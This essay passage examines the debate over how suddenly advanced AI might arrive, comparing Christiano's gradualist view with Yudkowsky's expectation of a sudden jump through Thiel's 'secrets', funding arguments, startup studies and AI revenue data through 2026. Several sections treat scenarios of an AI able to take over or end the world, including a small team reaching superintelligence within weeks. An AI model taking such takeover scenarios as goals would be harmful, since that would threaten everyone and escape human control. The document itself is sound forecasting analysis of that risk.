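There can be very few people near the top even if people develop in ordinary ways. Shulman said that finding someone extreme in several traits at once becomes very hard as the number of traits grows, even though such traits are somewhat correlated. Suppose a job needs ten unrelated traits, each of which one person in ten has. Among eight billion people, the expected number with all ten is 0.8, and only about 72 people have exactly nine. Those 72 are near-equals in one sense, but they would be almost impossible to find, and they might do the job badly if it needs all ten traits.

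Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an explanation that depends less on talent. In his experience, people who enter a field early often keep an advantage over more talented people who come later. Early employees also tend to understand a company better, because they know how it came to work the way it does. If he is right, Jobs was hard to replace partly because nobody could buy 35 years of experience with Apple and its industry. An AI company with an early start might have a similar advantage, but rivals could watch that advantage grow.

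Christiano objected that variation between people is a poor guide to technology. He expects future progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and thinks the many existing records of technologies and AI tests are a much closer comparison for future AI than the search for a new head of Apple. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists were choosing where to apply their rule after seeing where it worked. This is a fair challenge, but Christiano's distinction can be justified without knowing the results. Jobs's lack of a near-equal concerns how ability varies among people alive at one time, while a takeoff concerns how AI changes over time, and engineers usually build a new AI system by modifying the previous one. If AI projects were as sparse as Yudkowsky believes exceptional people are, the leading project might be far ahead of the second, but its own system from six months earlier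 could still be a close predecessor.

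## The argument about secrets and competition

Christiano expects weaker AI to give warning of stronger AI because many companies will be working toward the same advances. Yudkowsky thinks most of those companies may not know to look for the decisive step, so whoever finds it may have no close competitors. Peter Thiel says the best startups depend on discoveries of this kind, which he calls secrets.

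### Secrets in crowded markets

Thiel set out the idea in *Zero to One*, his 2014 book about startups. Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship* explains that he divides truths into conventions that everyone accepts, mysteries, and secrets that people can find out. *Founding Secrets* (2015), a startup founder's blog post, quotes his claim that "every great business is built around a secret that's hidden from the outside". A secret can be about nature or about people, such as what they would buy if someone offered it. The founder adds that some of his own secrets sound obvious when said aloud, yet people still ignore them.

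In one of Thiel's examples, Airbnb's founders saw that people would rent out rooms in their own homes to strangers, at a time when hotels and travel websites were already competing hard for travelers. If he is right, competitors in a crowded market can all miss something valuable because they are searching in the same places. He thinks many people don't look because they assume someone smarter would already have found anything worth finding.

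A big success is evidence of a secret only if rivals could have pursued the same opportunity earlier and failed to see it. Suppose a hundred startups try to deliver groceries, and one wins through hard work and luck. It may become as valuable as a startup whose idea its rivals had dismissed, but only the second startup had a secret. Airbnb is somewhere in between. VRBO had listed vacation homes online since 1995, so Airbnb's rivals had missed something narrower than the idea of renting homes online.

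### Two reasons to expect few surprises

In the 2021 discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano gave two reasons to doubt that a secret will decide the future of AI. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, which he considers a strong empirical fact about technology. Larger rewards also usually draw more people, which he considers a slightly weaker fact about society. Either reason alone would make a sudden success by a small group unlikely. A small group can't make an advance that takes thousands of people many years, and if an advance takes little work and brings enormous rewards, someone else has probably made it already.

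A surprise therefore requires an exception to both rules. Suppose one valuable advance in ten takes little work, and one in five attracts few people. If the two exceptions were independent, only one advance in fifty would combine them. But a secret can cause both, because when hardly anyone knows that an approach is promising, few people work on it, so the easy steps remain undone. As many as one advance in ten could then combine them.

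The two sides can interpret the Wright brothers' case differently. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that Yudkowsky would say the brothers knew a secret. Christiano would say that many people could see roughly how to invent an airplane, but few bothered because the first ones would be worth so little.

Nate Soares, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the comparison to AI. He said that in Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the first flight was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, and the field is now in a stage comparable to the long period of work that led to useful airliners. Yudkowsky, by Soares's account, thinks that AI has not yet had its first flight.

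### The funding argument

Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* applies this reasoning to funding. Suppose an AI that could take over the world costs $8 billion. A $4 billion project six months earlier would almost certainly have been worth funding too, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The same is true of a $2 billion project a year before the final one, with smaller but still attractive profits. By the time anyone spends the $8 billion, a series of cheaper projects should have made their owners rich and alerted everyone else.

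The argument depends on three assumptions: that half the money buys something nearly as useful, that someone already knows what to spend it on, and that the owner can sell the result. A secret undermines the second assumption. If a researcher discovers the crucial method in September, nobody could have bought it in March, however much they spent.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky called its picture of AI "perfectly anti-Thielian". He pointed out that it rules out anyone spending $1 billion on the path to human-level AI before others have spent $100 million on that path. In his view, technology often advances in thinly funded parts of well-funded fields. The first nuclear pile was a small part of military research. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with that much computing power was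 building a similar system.

Christiano doesn't think AlphaGo counts against his view. He argued in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky that heavy spending on software in general is no reason to expect slow progress at Go. He expects spending on AI to reach trillions of dollars, which would leave few areas of AI with little funding. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because a project could then outspend everything before it.

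### Small teams, thresholds and regulation

Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but said that sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, and that core research groups often don't scale well past 50. If so, a company with ten times the budget may progress no faster than the right 50 people. But a large reward can also fund many separate teams of 50, each with its own idea. More teams make it less likely that only one will find an approach that works, unless they all overlook the same thing.

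If Yudkowsky's thresholds exist, the funding argument also fails, because half the money could buy far less than half the result. For example, an AI system may not work at all until its builders learn about batch normalization, a technique from 2015 that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano replied that this happens to individual projects all the time but rarely to the leading ones, because their builders have already made the easy improvements. His reply works for known techniques, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that depends on an undiscovered one.

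Regulation could prevent the cheaper AI from earning much even if it works. Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centers, and that at least one country would probably allow this. Yudkowsky replied that governments often all make the same mistake; for example, every developed country rejects open borders. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anyone to come from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. On that view, smooth growth in profits would not be strong evidence against a sudden takeoff.

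In the debate, Christiano said Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost, and he expected competitors to reduce this markup. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from 65 percent in fiscal 2022 to 75 percent in fiscal 2025. It rose even though everyone could see how profitable the business was and some of the world's richest companies were designing rival chips. So competition can take much longer to remove a lead than Christiano expected. Still, while Nvidia was ahead of other companies, its chips were only slightly better than the ones its customers had been buying from it for years.

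### Karnofsky's objection from failed startups

Holden Karnofsky worried that believing in secrets would commit him to believing too much. If he gave more than a 5 percent chance to the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Bensinger described, he didn't see how to avoid giving as high a chance to countless startups' claims that they are about to revolutionize an industry. Those startups' plans can also sound plausible in detail, and they depend on physical facts that an outsider can't judge.

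Karnofsky thought Thiel's own record could be significant evidence. He said Thiel had been a phenomenal investor but had backed many startups working on physical technology, none of which seemed to have come close to its grand vision. Some had made money by doing something far less exciting.

SpaceX is the obvious counterexample to Karnofsky's description. A *Book Review* of *Zero to One* lists it among the companies where Thiel was a key early investor, and his fund put in $20 million in 2008. SpaceX has not achieved its founding ambition of sending people to Mars, but it made reusing orbital rockets routine, which the established rocket companies had not done. Other cases fit Karnofsky's description better. Thiel's fund also backed Transatomic Power, which said its nuclear reactor would get up to 75 times as much electricity from a ton of uranium as ordinary reactors. The company later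 cut the figure to about twice as much and closed in 2018. Halcyon Molecular, which hoped to read DNA with electron microscopes, closed in 2012.

These three cases don't give a success rate, which would require a list of all such investments and a standard for success fixed in advance. Even a long run of failures would be only weak evidence against the view that secrets exist but are rare. If 20 startups each have a 5 percent chance of achieving their vision, all of them will fail about 36 percent of the time. If each has a 20 percent chance, all will fail only about 1 percent of the time, so 20 failures would be strong evidence against believing every good story.

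Karnofsky's deeper problem was finding a consistent reason to treat a sudden leap in AI as more likely than a startup's promised breakthrough. The only one he could offer on Yudkowsky's behalf was that general intelligence is "different". Soares noticed that each of them got wrong predictions when he tried to use the other's reasoning. When Yudkowsky applied gradualism, it implied that Steve Jobs would find a successor, and the belief in secrets, when Karnofsky applied it, implied that Thiel's startups would succeed.

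### Bensinger and Shah on physics and past cases

Bensinger thinks market behavior is the wrong place to look for such a reason. Even in a perfectly efficient market, people can act only on what they know, so undiscovered facts about physics can still surprise them. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials, many scientists and a huge industrial project because of how nuclear physics works. If the physics had allowed it, a lone researcher might have built a bomb in secret, much as Andrew Wiles worked alone for seven years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

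He asked the others to imagine that an alien had told people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs that destroy cities. People could have learned almost nothing about the bombs' power from the history of ships and buildings. Even rough reasoning about the physics would have been more useful. He made the same argument about AI. The first AI able to do science as well as humans may be poor compared with later ones, but its effects will depend on what scientific reasoning can do, not on how little the first steam engine or telescope changed the world.

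Rohin Shah replied that people still need a starting probability when they don't know the details. If about one technology in twenty has had a sudden large impact, he would start at 5 percent, even without knowing why such impacts are rare. He compared this to a claim that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't have one, so a low probability is reasonable. The probability should rise if Alice loves Halloween, and rise a lot if she runs a haunted house every year.

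Shah agreed that "totally new physics" would be a good reason to move away from 5 percent, but he had no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from a neural network. Bensinger answered that he was appealing to what humans already show general intelligence can do, not to mysterious new physics. Human brains can handle particle physics and materials science, he argued, though neither field existed when those brains evolved. He compared looking up how often technologies take over the world to walking into a bookstore and worrying that most stores don't sell books.

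Strong evidence can considerably raise a starting probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Evidence ten times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't would raise the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. Shah and Bensinger therefore disagree mainly about whether the human brain is evidence of that strength. Richard Ngo found Bensinger's point about physics fairly compelling but still thought history was useful for other questions, such as how often progress depends on a great leap of insight.

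Ngo's distinction matters because physics determines what a device can do once it works, but not how many people are trying to build it or who will succeed first. Nuclear fission was new physics when chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and laboratories in several countries confirmed it within months. Building the bomb still took about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers. The weapon's power supports Bensinger, while the cost and the quick spread of the discovery fit Christiano's two beliefs. But the US government kept the project secret, so most of the world had no warning.

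Bensinger was mainly criticizing people who call a sudden leap "bonkers" and give it about a 5 percent chance. He said he would understand someone who gave it a 25 percent chance but found Yudkowsky's confidence unreasonable. Christiano is close to that position. He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects.

### Foresight, skill and luck

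If great companies depend on secrets, their founders should often know early that they have found something. Catalini, Guzman and Stern (2019), in *Passive Versus Active Growth*, tested a related idea by asking how many successful companies had set out to become large. They contrast Amazon with the Mexican restaurant chain Chipotle. From the start, Jeff Bezos intended Amazon to grow fast. Steve Ells opened the first Chipotle with a loan from his parents, hoping it would pay for a fine-dining restaurant. He planned a chain only after that first restaurant did unexpectedly well.

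Catalini and his coauthors used registration records for 10.45 million firms founded in 34 American states from 1995 to 2005. They looked for three early signs of ambition: registering in Delaware, which costs more but suits outside investors; obtaining or applying for a patent within about a year; and obtaining or applying for a trademark in the same period. Firms with all three were 279 times as likely to go public or be sold for a significant sum within ten years as firms with none.

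In this sense, 13,292 firms, or 0.13 percent, succeeded. Catalini and colleagues estimate that 48 to 61 percent of them had aimed for growth from the start. When they counted only stock market listings and sales above $100 million, the range rose to 78 to 94 percent. The lower figure in each range counts firms that showed at least one early sign or received venture capital. The higher figure adds an estimate for ambitious firms that did neither.

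Most very large successes, then, were not accidents like Chipotle's. But far more firms showed signs of ambition than succeeded. About 376,000 firms, or 3.6 percent of the total, showed one of the three signs by registering in Delaware. Only about 5,700 of the successful firms showed any of the three, so at most 1.5 percent of the firms with a sign succeeded. Their founders may have known what kind of company they wanted, but very few knew that it would succeed.

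These early choices also don't prove that founders had a secret. A founder can register in Delaware and file a patent while pursuing the same idea as many rivals. Catalini and his coauthors point out that the choices don't necessarily cause growth, either. Venture funding doesn't fully explain why the choices predict success, since *Hidden in Plain Sight* finds that choices that predict venture funding also strongly predict success among firms that never received any.

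Repeat founders offer a more direct test of luck. If success were pure luck, founders who had succeeded once would do no better than anyone else the next time. The economists Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein studied American founders with venture funding and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30 percent chance of succeeding again, compared with about 20 percent for both first-time founders and those who had failed before.

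Much of the advantage came from choosing the right industry at the right time. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52 percent went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had once picked a good industry and year tended to do so again. The economists suggest that a reputation for good timing can itself help, because suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder they expect to succeed.

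A 30 percent success rate still means that most successful founders failed the next time, so luck matters a great deal. Founders also more likely carried judgment, contacts, reputation and management ability from one company to the next than a secret in Thiel's sense, which usually belongs to one idea. Good timing comes closest to a secret, but many founders and investors saw the opportunity in computers in 1983 and pursued it at the same time.

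Investors' results are just as hard to interpret. The Norwegian angel investors who did better than others may simply have helped their companies more after investing. *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists* (Ando, 2025) fits a model to American data and attributes around 22 percent of the growth of venture-backed companies to their investors' advice on management. Investors who give good advice can earn high returns without seeing an opportunity that others missed.

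A record from before a company's success showing that well-informed people rejected its idea would be better evidence of a secret. Airbnb has such a record, because in 2008 its founders offered seven prominent investors a tenth of the company for $150,000 and none of them accepted. But investors turn down most startups, including thousands that later fail. To learn whether rejected ideas often contain something valuable that investors missed, researchers would have to follow all of them, and the studies of founders and investors described here don't do that.

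### Byrnes's case for a small team

Some researchers still expect a secret to decide the future of AI, even though companies now spend enormous sums developing it. The best-known recent argument for this view is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Astera Institute. It describes the old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Most AI safety researchers now consider this very unlikely, but Byrnes thinks something close to it could happen.

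Byrnes's argument depends on language models not being the path to superintelligence. According to Shapira's summary in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau before they become truly dangerous. He thinks the real danger will come from AI that learns more as the human brain does, using a form of reinforcement learning in which one part of the system chooses actions and another judges how well things are going. The brain already works by some such method, and it uses far less power than a data center. If he is right and most of the industry's money is going into a different method, the many competitors that Christiano relies on are working on the wrong one.

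Byrnes also thinks the dangerous stretch of research could be short. He has suggested that getting from an early version of this AI to superintelligence might take about 30 person-years. The computing power would already exist, because companies would have built it for language models. Outsiders might see nothing impressive until the research was nearly finished.

An AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes gave a strict version of the scenario about a 3 percent chance. In this version, a team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of what large companies use, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The researcher gave about a 10 percent chance to a broader possibility, that a new approach or a sudden improvement in algorithms produces at least two years' worth of progress at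 once before AI can fully automate AI research.

The low figures rest partly on the history of technology, in which a poor version usually comes before a good one. The researcher also expects the first system with a new ability to need much more computing power than later versions, which would favor large companies. The huge investment in AI is further evidence against the small-team view, because gradualists had predicted it and Yudkowsky had not. The researcher judged this evidence to favor gradualism by only about two to one, so someone who had been 90 percent sure of the small-team view would still be about 82 percent sure.

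Language models have also kept improving quickly since Byrnes published his essay in June 2025. This is some evidence against a plateau, though one could still come later. Many researchers are already looking for alternatives to language models, so if one team found a brain-like method, others might soon have it too.

The small amount of remaining work that Byrnes describes could help large companies as much as a small team. If that work takes 30 person-years, ten researchers would need three years. A company that learned of the method and put 300 people on it could finish in about five weeks, if the work divided evenly. Research rarely divides that well, and Yudkowsky's point about groups larger than 50 suggests that this work wouldn't. But a team of ten would still have to hide its progress for most of those three years, or finish the last part so quickly that nobody had time to copy it.

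## AI company revenue as a test of the two views

AI companies have sold their products for several years, so their revenue is a more direct test of the two views than the history of Amazon or Airbnb. Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly set up such a test in September 2021, when they compared their expectations for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. OpenAI had opened it to outside developers the month before.

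Christiano guessed that Codex's annual revenue would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky did not predict a growth curve, and said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

### Why they could not agree on a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether Codex was a jump. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a high level, because he thought the next-best coding assistant was useless. Christiano agreed that the older assistant was useless but said Codex wasn't useful yet either. He thought the important question was whether the first version of a technology arrives before or after the point where the technology would be a very big deal, and he expected it to arrive somewhat before.

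Yudkowsky was willing to consider a bet in which Christiano would win if Codex followed his curve and lose if it did "literally anything else". Christiano thought they would have to pick a figure and bet on whether the result was above or below it. But low revenue would have surprised neither of them, and Yudkowsky was reluctant to bet on a jump at any particular time. Yudkowsky then suggested that stagnation should count for neither side. Christiano would win if Codex revenue grew as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. He asked how they could measure that, but they never settled on an answer.

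Both men also thought revenue could mislead. Christiano pointed out that Codex's revenue could grow slowly even if its abilities jumped, because many programmers would have to adopt it. He also expected smooth progress to reach customers in steps, whose size would depend on when companies chose to release something. Yudkowsky added that a product can earn much less than the value it creates, especially if several companies compete to sell it.

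### What coding products earned

Under Christiano's guess, annual revenue would be at most $10 million in 2021, with the limit doubling each year to $320 million in 2026. No single product has an unbroken revenue record to compare with these limits. OpenAI withdrew the original Codex in 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent, a program that carries out whole programming tasks by itself. The closest substitute is the revenue of the leading coding products, although choosing the leaders biases the figures upward.

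GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, originally ran on Codex. Its owner, Microsoft, said in July 2024 that Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub was in 2018, when GitHub's revenue was roughly $200 million to $300 million a year. Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere, grew from a run rate of $100 million in January 2025 to $1 billion in November. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also reached a $1 billion run rate that November, six months after its general release. It then grew from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

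| Date | Product | Run rate | Most that Christiano's guess allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GitHub Copilot | over $200 million | $80 million |
| January 2025 | Cursor | $100 million | $160 million |
| November 2025 | Cursor | $1 billion | $160 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | $160 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | $2.5 billion | $320 million |
| End of April 2026 | Claude Code | over $10 billion | $320 million |
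| June 2026 | Claude Code | over $14 billion | $320 million |

These figures overlap, because Cursor pays Anthropic and OpenAI for many of the models it uses.

OpenAI has mostly published user numbers rather than revenue for its current Codex. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports that weekly users rose from about 600,000 at the start of 2026 to 5 million on June 3. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work, a related product for office tasks, together had more than 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Part of that increase came from combining products, since Codex's desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July.

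Christiano badly underestimated how fast revenue would grow. Claude Code's revenue in June 2026 was more than 40 times the highest figure consistent with his guess, and his curve would not reach $14 billion until after 2031. Yudkowsky would easily have won a bet on "literally anything else". But his win would have been little evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, because he would also have won if revenue had grown smoothly but faster than Christiano guessed.

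Claude Code's growth was fairly smooth. Its run rate doubled from $500 million in early September 2025 to $1 billion in November, then passed through $2.5 billion, $6 billion and $10 billion on the way to $14 billion in mid-June 2026. If it had kept doubling every two and a half months, it would have reached about $7 billion by then, so it was one doubling, or two and a half months, ahead of its earlier trend. However, two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and reports a month apart can't show what happened in a particular week.

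Its launch was more abrupt, since it reached $500 million less than four months after general release. But programmers were already paying hundreds of millions of dollars a year for other coding assistants. The size of the jump depends on whether one measures a product or its field, as with the Wright brothers.

By August the surge was over. 虎嗅网 cites the data tracker TickerTrends, which estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2 percent over four weeks, while Codex grew 20.8 percent. At 5.2 percent, Claude Code would nearly double in a year, the rate Christiano had guessed, but from a far higher level.

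### OpenAI and Anthropic together

A single company's revenue can surge because it takes customers from a rival. To remove much of this effect, You and Bye add the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make up most of the market for the most advanced AI models. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It doubled about every seven months in 2024, every five months in 2025 and every four months in the first part of 2026.

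One way to measure the jumpiness that Yudkowsky asked about is to see how much of the total log growth came in each period.

| Period | Growth | Share of log growth | Share under steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 29% | 38% |
| 2025 | 4.6-fold | 39% | 38% |
| January to August 2026 | 3.5-fold | 32% | 24% |

The shares are close to what steady growth would give, with some acceleration. Nvidia's revenue was much jumpier, since its two best years supplied about twice the share of log growth that they would have under steady growth. At their 2024 growth rate, the two AI companies would have reached about $40 billion by August 2026 and $105 billion about ten months later.

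However, this record begins more than a year after ChatGPT launched, so it leaves out the most abrupt change in OpenAI's history. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, and its run rate was $2 billion by the end of 2023. More than half of the company's log growth from 2022 to late 2026 happened in that period, which was only about a third of the time. A record that starts in 2022 therefore supports Yudkowsky's view better than one that starts in 2024.

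### Testing for a change of trend

Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) tests whether one steady growth rate can describe OpenAI's revenue from March 2023 to August 2025, or whether the rate changed once during that period. On a logarithmic scale, a single change in growth rate appears as one bend in an otherwise straight line.

A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI needed a way to penalize the extra flexibility. It used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

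BIC = k ln(n) - 2 ln(L).

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of quantities adjusted to fit them, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lower score is preferred. If the bend adds two quantities, its date and the second growth rate, the bent line scores lower only if it makes the data more than n times as probable as the straight line does. With 20 revenue reports, that means more than 20 times as probable.

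The bent line fit OpenAI's revenue best, with the bend at the end of 2023. Before then, revenue grew 13.8-fold a year (90 percent interval 9.5 to 20). Afterward it grew 3.2-fold a year (interval 3.0 to 3.4). The single bend was therefore a slowdown, which came after the first rush of customers to ChatGPT.

The test can detect a change in growth rate but not a sudden jump in revenue, because the two parts of the bent line have to meet. Such a jump would show up at most as a short, steep stretch. The slower trend did fit later revenue well. Starting from $13 billion in August 2025, it implies about $42 billion a year later, and You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion.

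Anthropic's revenue was less predictable. After each company had passed $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, so Epoch AI projected that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Christiano thinks smooth progress makes such forecasts possible, and this one turned out well. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

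Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated unexpectedly. Epoch AI had suggested that it might already be slowing, to about sevenfold a year, and cited reporting that both companies expected slower growth in 2026 than their recent trends implied. Sevenfold annual growth would have taken Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to about $28 billion by the end of July, but it reportedly reached $65 billion.

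### ChatGPT and coding agents

You and Bye connect the two periods of unusually fast growth to two products. ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4, turned OpenAI from a niche supplier into a company with a revenue run rate above $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. The later acceleration began when coding agents became good enough for wide use, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. You and Bye suggest that revenue may follow a series of S-curves, with each new ability bringing in customers quickly until most interested customers have signed up.

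ChatGPT succeeded without a sudden advance in the underlying technology. OpenAI had finished training the first version's base model in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The chat window and free access made these models' abilities available to everyone. This fits both Christiano's remark that the size of the steps depends on release decisions and Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in technology can have a large effect on the market.

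Small monthly gains in reliability could explain a sudden rise in revenue from coding agents. Suppose a programming task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of such tasks, while a later one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent. A customer who would pay only for an agent that usually succeeds would buy only the later one. However, customers have different tasks and standards, so they would probably not all start paying at once.

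### How the two companies count revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic account for sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on factors such as who controls the relationship with the customer.

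The difference created a false jump in the autumn of 2026. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That figure turned out to be an estimate for investors of what OpenAI would report under Anthropic's method. OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. Someone who compared the September report with a later one could have concluded that OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its revenue.

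Mixing the two methods also affects the combined total. If Anthropic's method had always raised OpenAI's figures by 40 percent, as it did in September, their combined growth from January to August 2026 would have been about 3.2-fold instead of 3.5-fold. Some of the measured acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, but most of it remains after this adjustment. Anthropic would still have been ahead in the second quarter.

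### The slowdown in late 2026

Combined revenue growth was already slowing when You and Bye published their figures in August. Revenue had nearly doubled in the first three months of the year, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. They warn against taking this comparison literally because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

Anthropic's accounts are clearer evidence. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Sustained for a year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue by about 35 and the later rate by a little under five.

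Growth may have slowed more sharply than these percentages show. Revenue of $17 billion in three months amounts to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July. Unless the two figures measure different things, revenue grew little in August and September.

OpenAI's growth was uneven. Its sales reportedly grew by 18 percent in the second quarter (Semafor, *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO*, 2026) and by 50 percent in the third (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Combined growth over the two quarters almost exactly matches the earlier trend of 3.2-fold a year, or about 34 percent a quarter.

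*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that growth had stalled by the end of November, with OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, which implies it had expected about $62 billion. Extending the 3.2-fold trend from August 2025 gives $61 billion, so OpenAI seems to have planned for the trend to continue.

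Two flat months are weak evidence about the whole industry. Forlini cites a report that partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model and describes strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, so customers may be spending elsewhere. OpenAI also says it is growing rapidly and its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. It declined to explain how it calculates its overall run rate, which depends partly on projected customer usage.

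A slowdown in revenue growth doesn't clearly favor either view. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* describes growth that accelerates continuously, but his argument doesn't require growth to be faster every year. Yudkowsky can accept a plateau too, because he expects the decisive advance to come from something other than more sales of existing products.

### What each side can claim

Christiano can claim that AI became valuable in stages. In 2021 he argued that if AI could end the world without warning, AI products worth $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly. No product has reached that level suddenly. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch to reach it in combined revenue, and investors could follow their progress throughout. Coding assistants also developed roughly as he described, going from nearly useless to slightly better to greatly speeding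 up programming.

Yudkowsky can point out that Christiano's only numerical forecast for Codex was too low by a factor of 40. Yudkowsky had predicted that Codex's abilities would jump and that outsiders would imitate it, and at least the imitators came. His view also allows for products that suddenly become useful, as coding agents seem to have done. But he had allowed for stagnation too, so his forecast fit nearly any outcome and deserves little credit, though more than Christiano's.

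Revenue supports Christiano's view that progress is smooth, with ChatGPT's first year as the main exception. It doesn't support his more cautious expectations about speed, and speed affects how much warning people get. If a company's revenue doubles every four months, it can grow from $1 billion to $64 billion in two years without a jump. A government that took two years to pass a law in response to an industry growing at that rate would end up regulating one 64 times as large.

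### Heavy investment as evidence

Christiano estimated in 2021 that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research. He expected this to rise to trillions, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Yudkowsky thought investment would rise rapidly only if AI could earn huge profits in a way that regulators didn't block.

Companies have since moved a long way toward Christiano's figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of this spending is for serving customers rather than research, and Anthropic's commitments cover more than one year, but investment on this scale still favors the gradualist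 view.

The revenue is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had explained how that view could still be right. At the end of the exchange he wrote that a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research, and the system that ends the world could still be "a weird prototype off to one side". Large budgets make such a prototype less likely to go unnoticed, because more researchers are looking, but they also make it easier to fund. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing can put $1 billion into an unusual method by moving 2 percent of that budget.

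The speed of investment matters as well as its size. Christiano's condition for moving toward Yudkowsky's view was a single year in which research spending reached ten times the total of all earlier years. A little algebra shows how extreme that is. If spending multiplies by g every year and this year's spending is x, all earlier spending adds up to

x/g + x/g² + x/g³ + ... = x/(g - 1).

If spending grows g-fold every year, each year's spending is therefore g - 1 times the total of all earlier years. Spending that triples every year is twice the earlier total, and spending must grow elevenfold a year to be ten times that total. OpenAI's spending on computing thus falls well short of Christiano's condition. The industry as a whole is probably further from it, because Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their computing power faster than everyone else. OpenAI's forecasts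 for its data centers suggest growth of around 2.5-fold a year through 2027.

### What revenue can miss

Yudkowsky's warning about competition has proved relevant. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Without them, and with the same usage, its revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47. Semafor describes a price war with Chinese companies, some of whose models are only slightly less advanced. If prices fall as fast as usage rises, revenue stays flat while customers get more out of AI.

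OpenAI seems to have a similar gap. Its coding and office agents had about 20 million weekly users in August 2026 and more than 40 million in October, while the company's total run rate rose from just over $40 billion to about $50 billion. Many of the new users may pay little or nothing, but some probably find the products useful. A sudden improvement in what AI can do could therefore have a delayed or small effect on revenue.

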